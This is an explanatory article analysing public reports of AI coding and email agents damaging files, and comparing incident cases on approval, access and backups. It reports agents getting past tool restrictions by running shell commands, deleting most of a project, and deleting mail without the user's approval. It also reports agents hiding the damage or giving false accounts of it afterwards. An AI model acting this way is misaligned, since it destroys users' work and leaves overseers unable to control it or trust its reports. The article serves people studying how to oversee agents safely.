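*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looks more broadly at why agents damage files. It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, including 205 from GitHub, where programmers report faults. In 158 reports, the harm was confirmed. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

Faults in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218 reports, the model's own mistakes to 168, and problems with user review to 105. The review problems were mainly automatic approval (80 reports) and uninformative prompts (31). Many reports had several causes. In 77, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools didn't cover system commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with those tools could often open it with a command. In 28, the user's instruction had dropped out of a long conversation,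 as it did with Yue's inbox.

One report describes a fairly clear case of removing a safeguard too early. A Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But a reviewer would not necessarily have prevented the accidents in all 80 cases of automatic approval. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine even if the script contains harmful code, and many users would have approved it.

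Backups often determined how serious the damage was. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to recover from, and 31% were easy to recover from. Companies also can't count on the agent to report the problem. In cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time.

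### Separating the causes

None of the main cases is a clear example of a company removing approval too early. In such a case, the company would have dropped a working approval step without enough evidence and then suffered an error that its reviewer would probably have caught.

| Case | Approval before the failure | Excessive access | Poor backups | Staffing cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | None apparent | No | No | Yes |
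| Commonwealth Bank | None apparent | No | No | Planned, then reversed |
| Kiro | Second approval reportedly not required | Yes, by Amazon's account | Unknown | No known link |
| Amazon, 5 March | Formal process skipped | Unknown | Unknown | No known link |
| PocketOS | Instruction only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yue's inbox | Instruction only | Yes | Unknown | No |

Yue came closest to removing approval, because she trusted the agent with her real inbox after it had done well on a practice one. But she still wanted to approve each deletion, and the agent acted without her approval. At Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, the AI replaced people who did the work, not people who checked it. Those companies needed enough staff for the cases the AI handled badly, and a way to find out how many there were.

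It is unclear whether Amazon's job cuts contributed to its retail outages. Roytburg notes that the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, shortly before the outages. A connection is plausible because fewer experienced engineers could mean hastier reviews. But the cuts covered many parts of the company, and the published accounts don't show that anyone who left would have reviewed the changes that failed.

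A company investigating an incident can ask which single change would most reliably have prevented the loss. For PocketOS, that was a token that couldn't delete data, with separate backups as a second defence. For Amazon's 5 March outage, it was probably software that blocks deployment of any change without a recorded approval. Adding an approval step after every incident instead would give reviewers more to read without fixing the excessive access or missing backup.

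### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Nobody can calculate how often removing approval leads to a serious failure, because companies whose agents pay refunds correctly without review have no incident to report, and so the number of companies that have removed approval is unknown. If 1,000 companies stopped approving an agent's work, 10% of them had a serious failure, and the press reported one failure in ten, readers would see ten stories. At the same reporting rate, they would also see ten stories if 10,000 companies stopped and 1% had a serious failure.

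The 290 reports also can't show whether automatic approval increases risk. It contributed to 28% of them, but Anthropic found that new Claude Code users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Automatic approval could therefore turn up in roughly 28% of reports even if it had no effect on risk. This comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that had harmed nobody. It also doesn't show that automatic approval is safe.

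Public reports also over-represent failures that are sudden and easy to see. In the same study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. The share across all harm may be lower, because someone who never discovers a damaged file can't report it. A retailer's wrongful refusals are even less likely to be reported, because the customer may assume the returns policy is just strict.

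Failures that a person approved are also missing from collections of AI incidents. If a clerk approves a bad refund that an agent proposed, the company will probably record it as the clerk's mistake. These collections may therefore make human approval look more effective than it is.

The people who supply the facts often have something at stake too. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has reason to blame an access setting, and its anonymous employees may have been unhappy about pressure to use the tool. Crane was a customer with a grievance against two suppliers. Their accounts can still be accurate, and they help identify ways a deployment can go wrong. The retailer could turn each account into a test, for example by checking whether its refund agent can find a password that gives it more access than it needs.

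Estimating a failure rate requires counting all actions, including those that went well. Vercel did this when it reported no reverts among 671 code changes that skipped human review.
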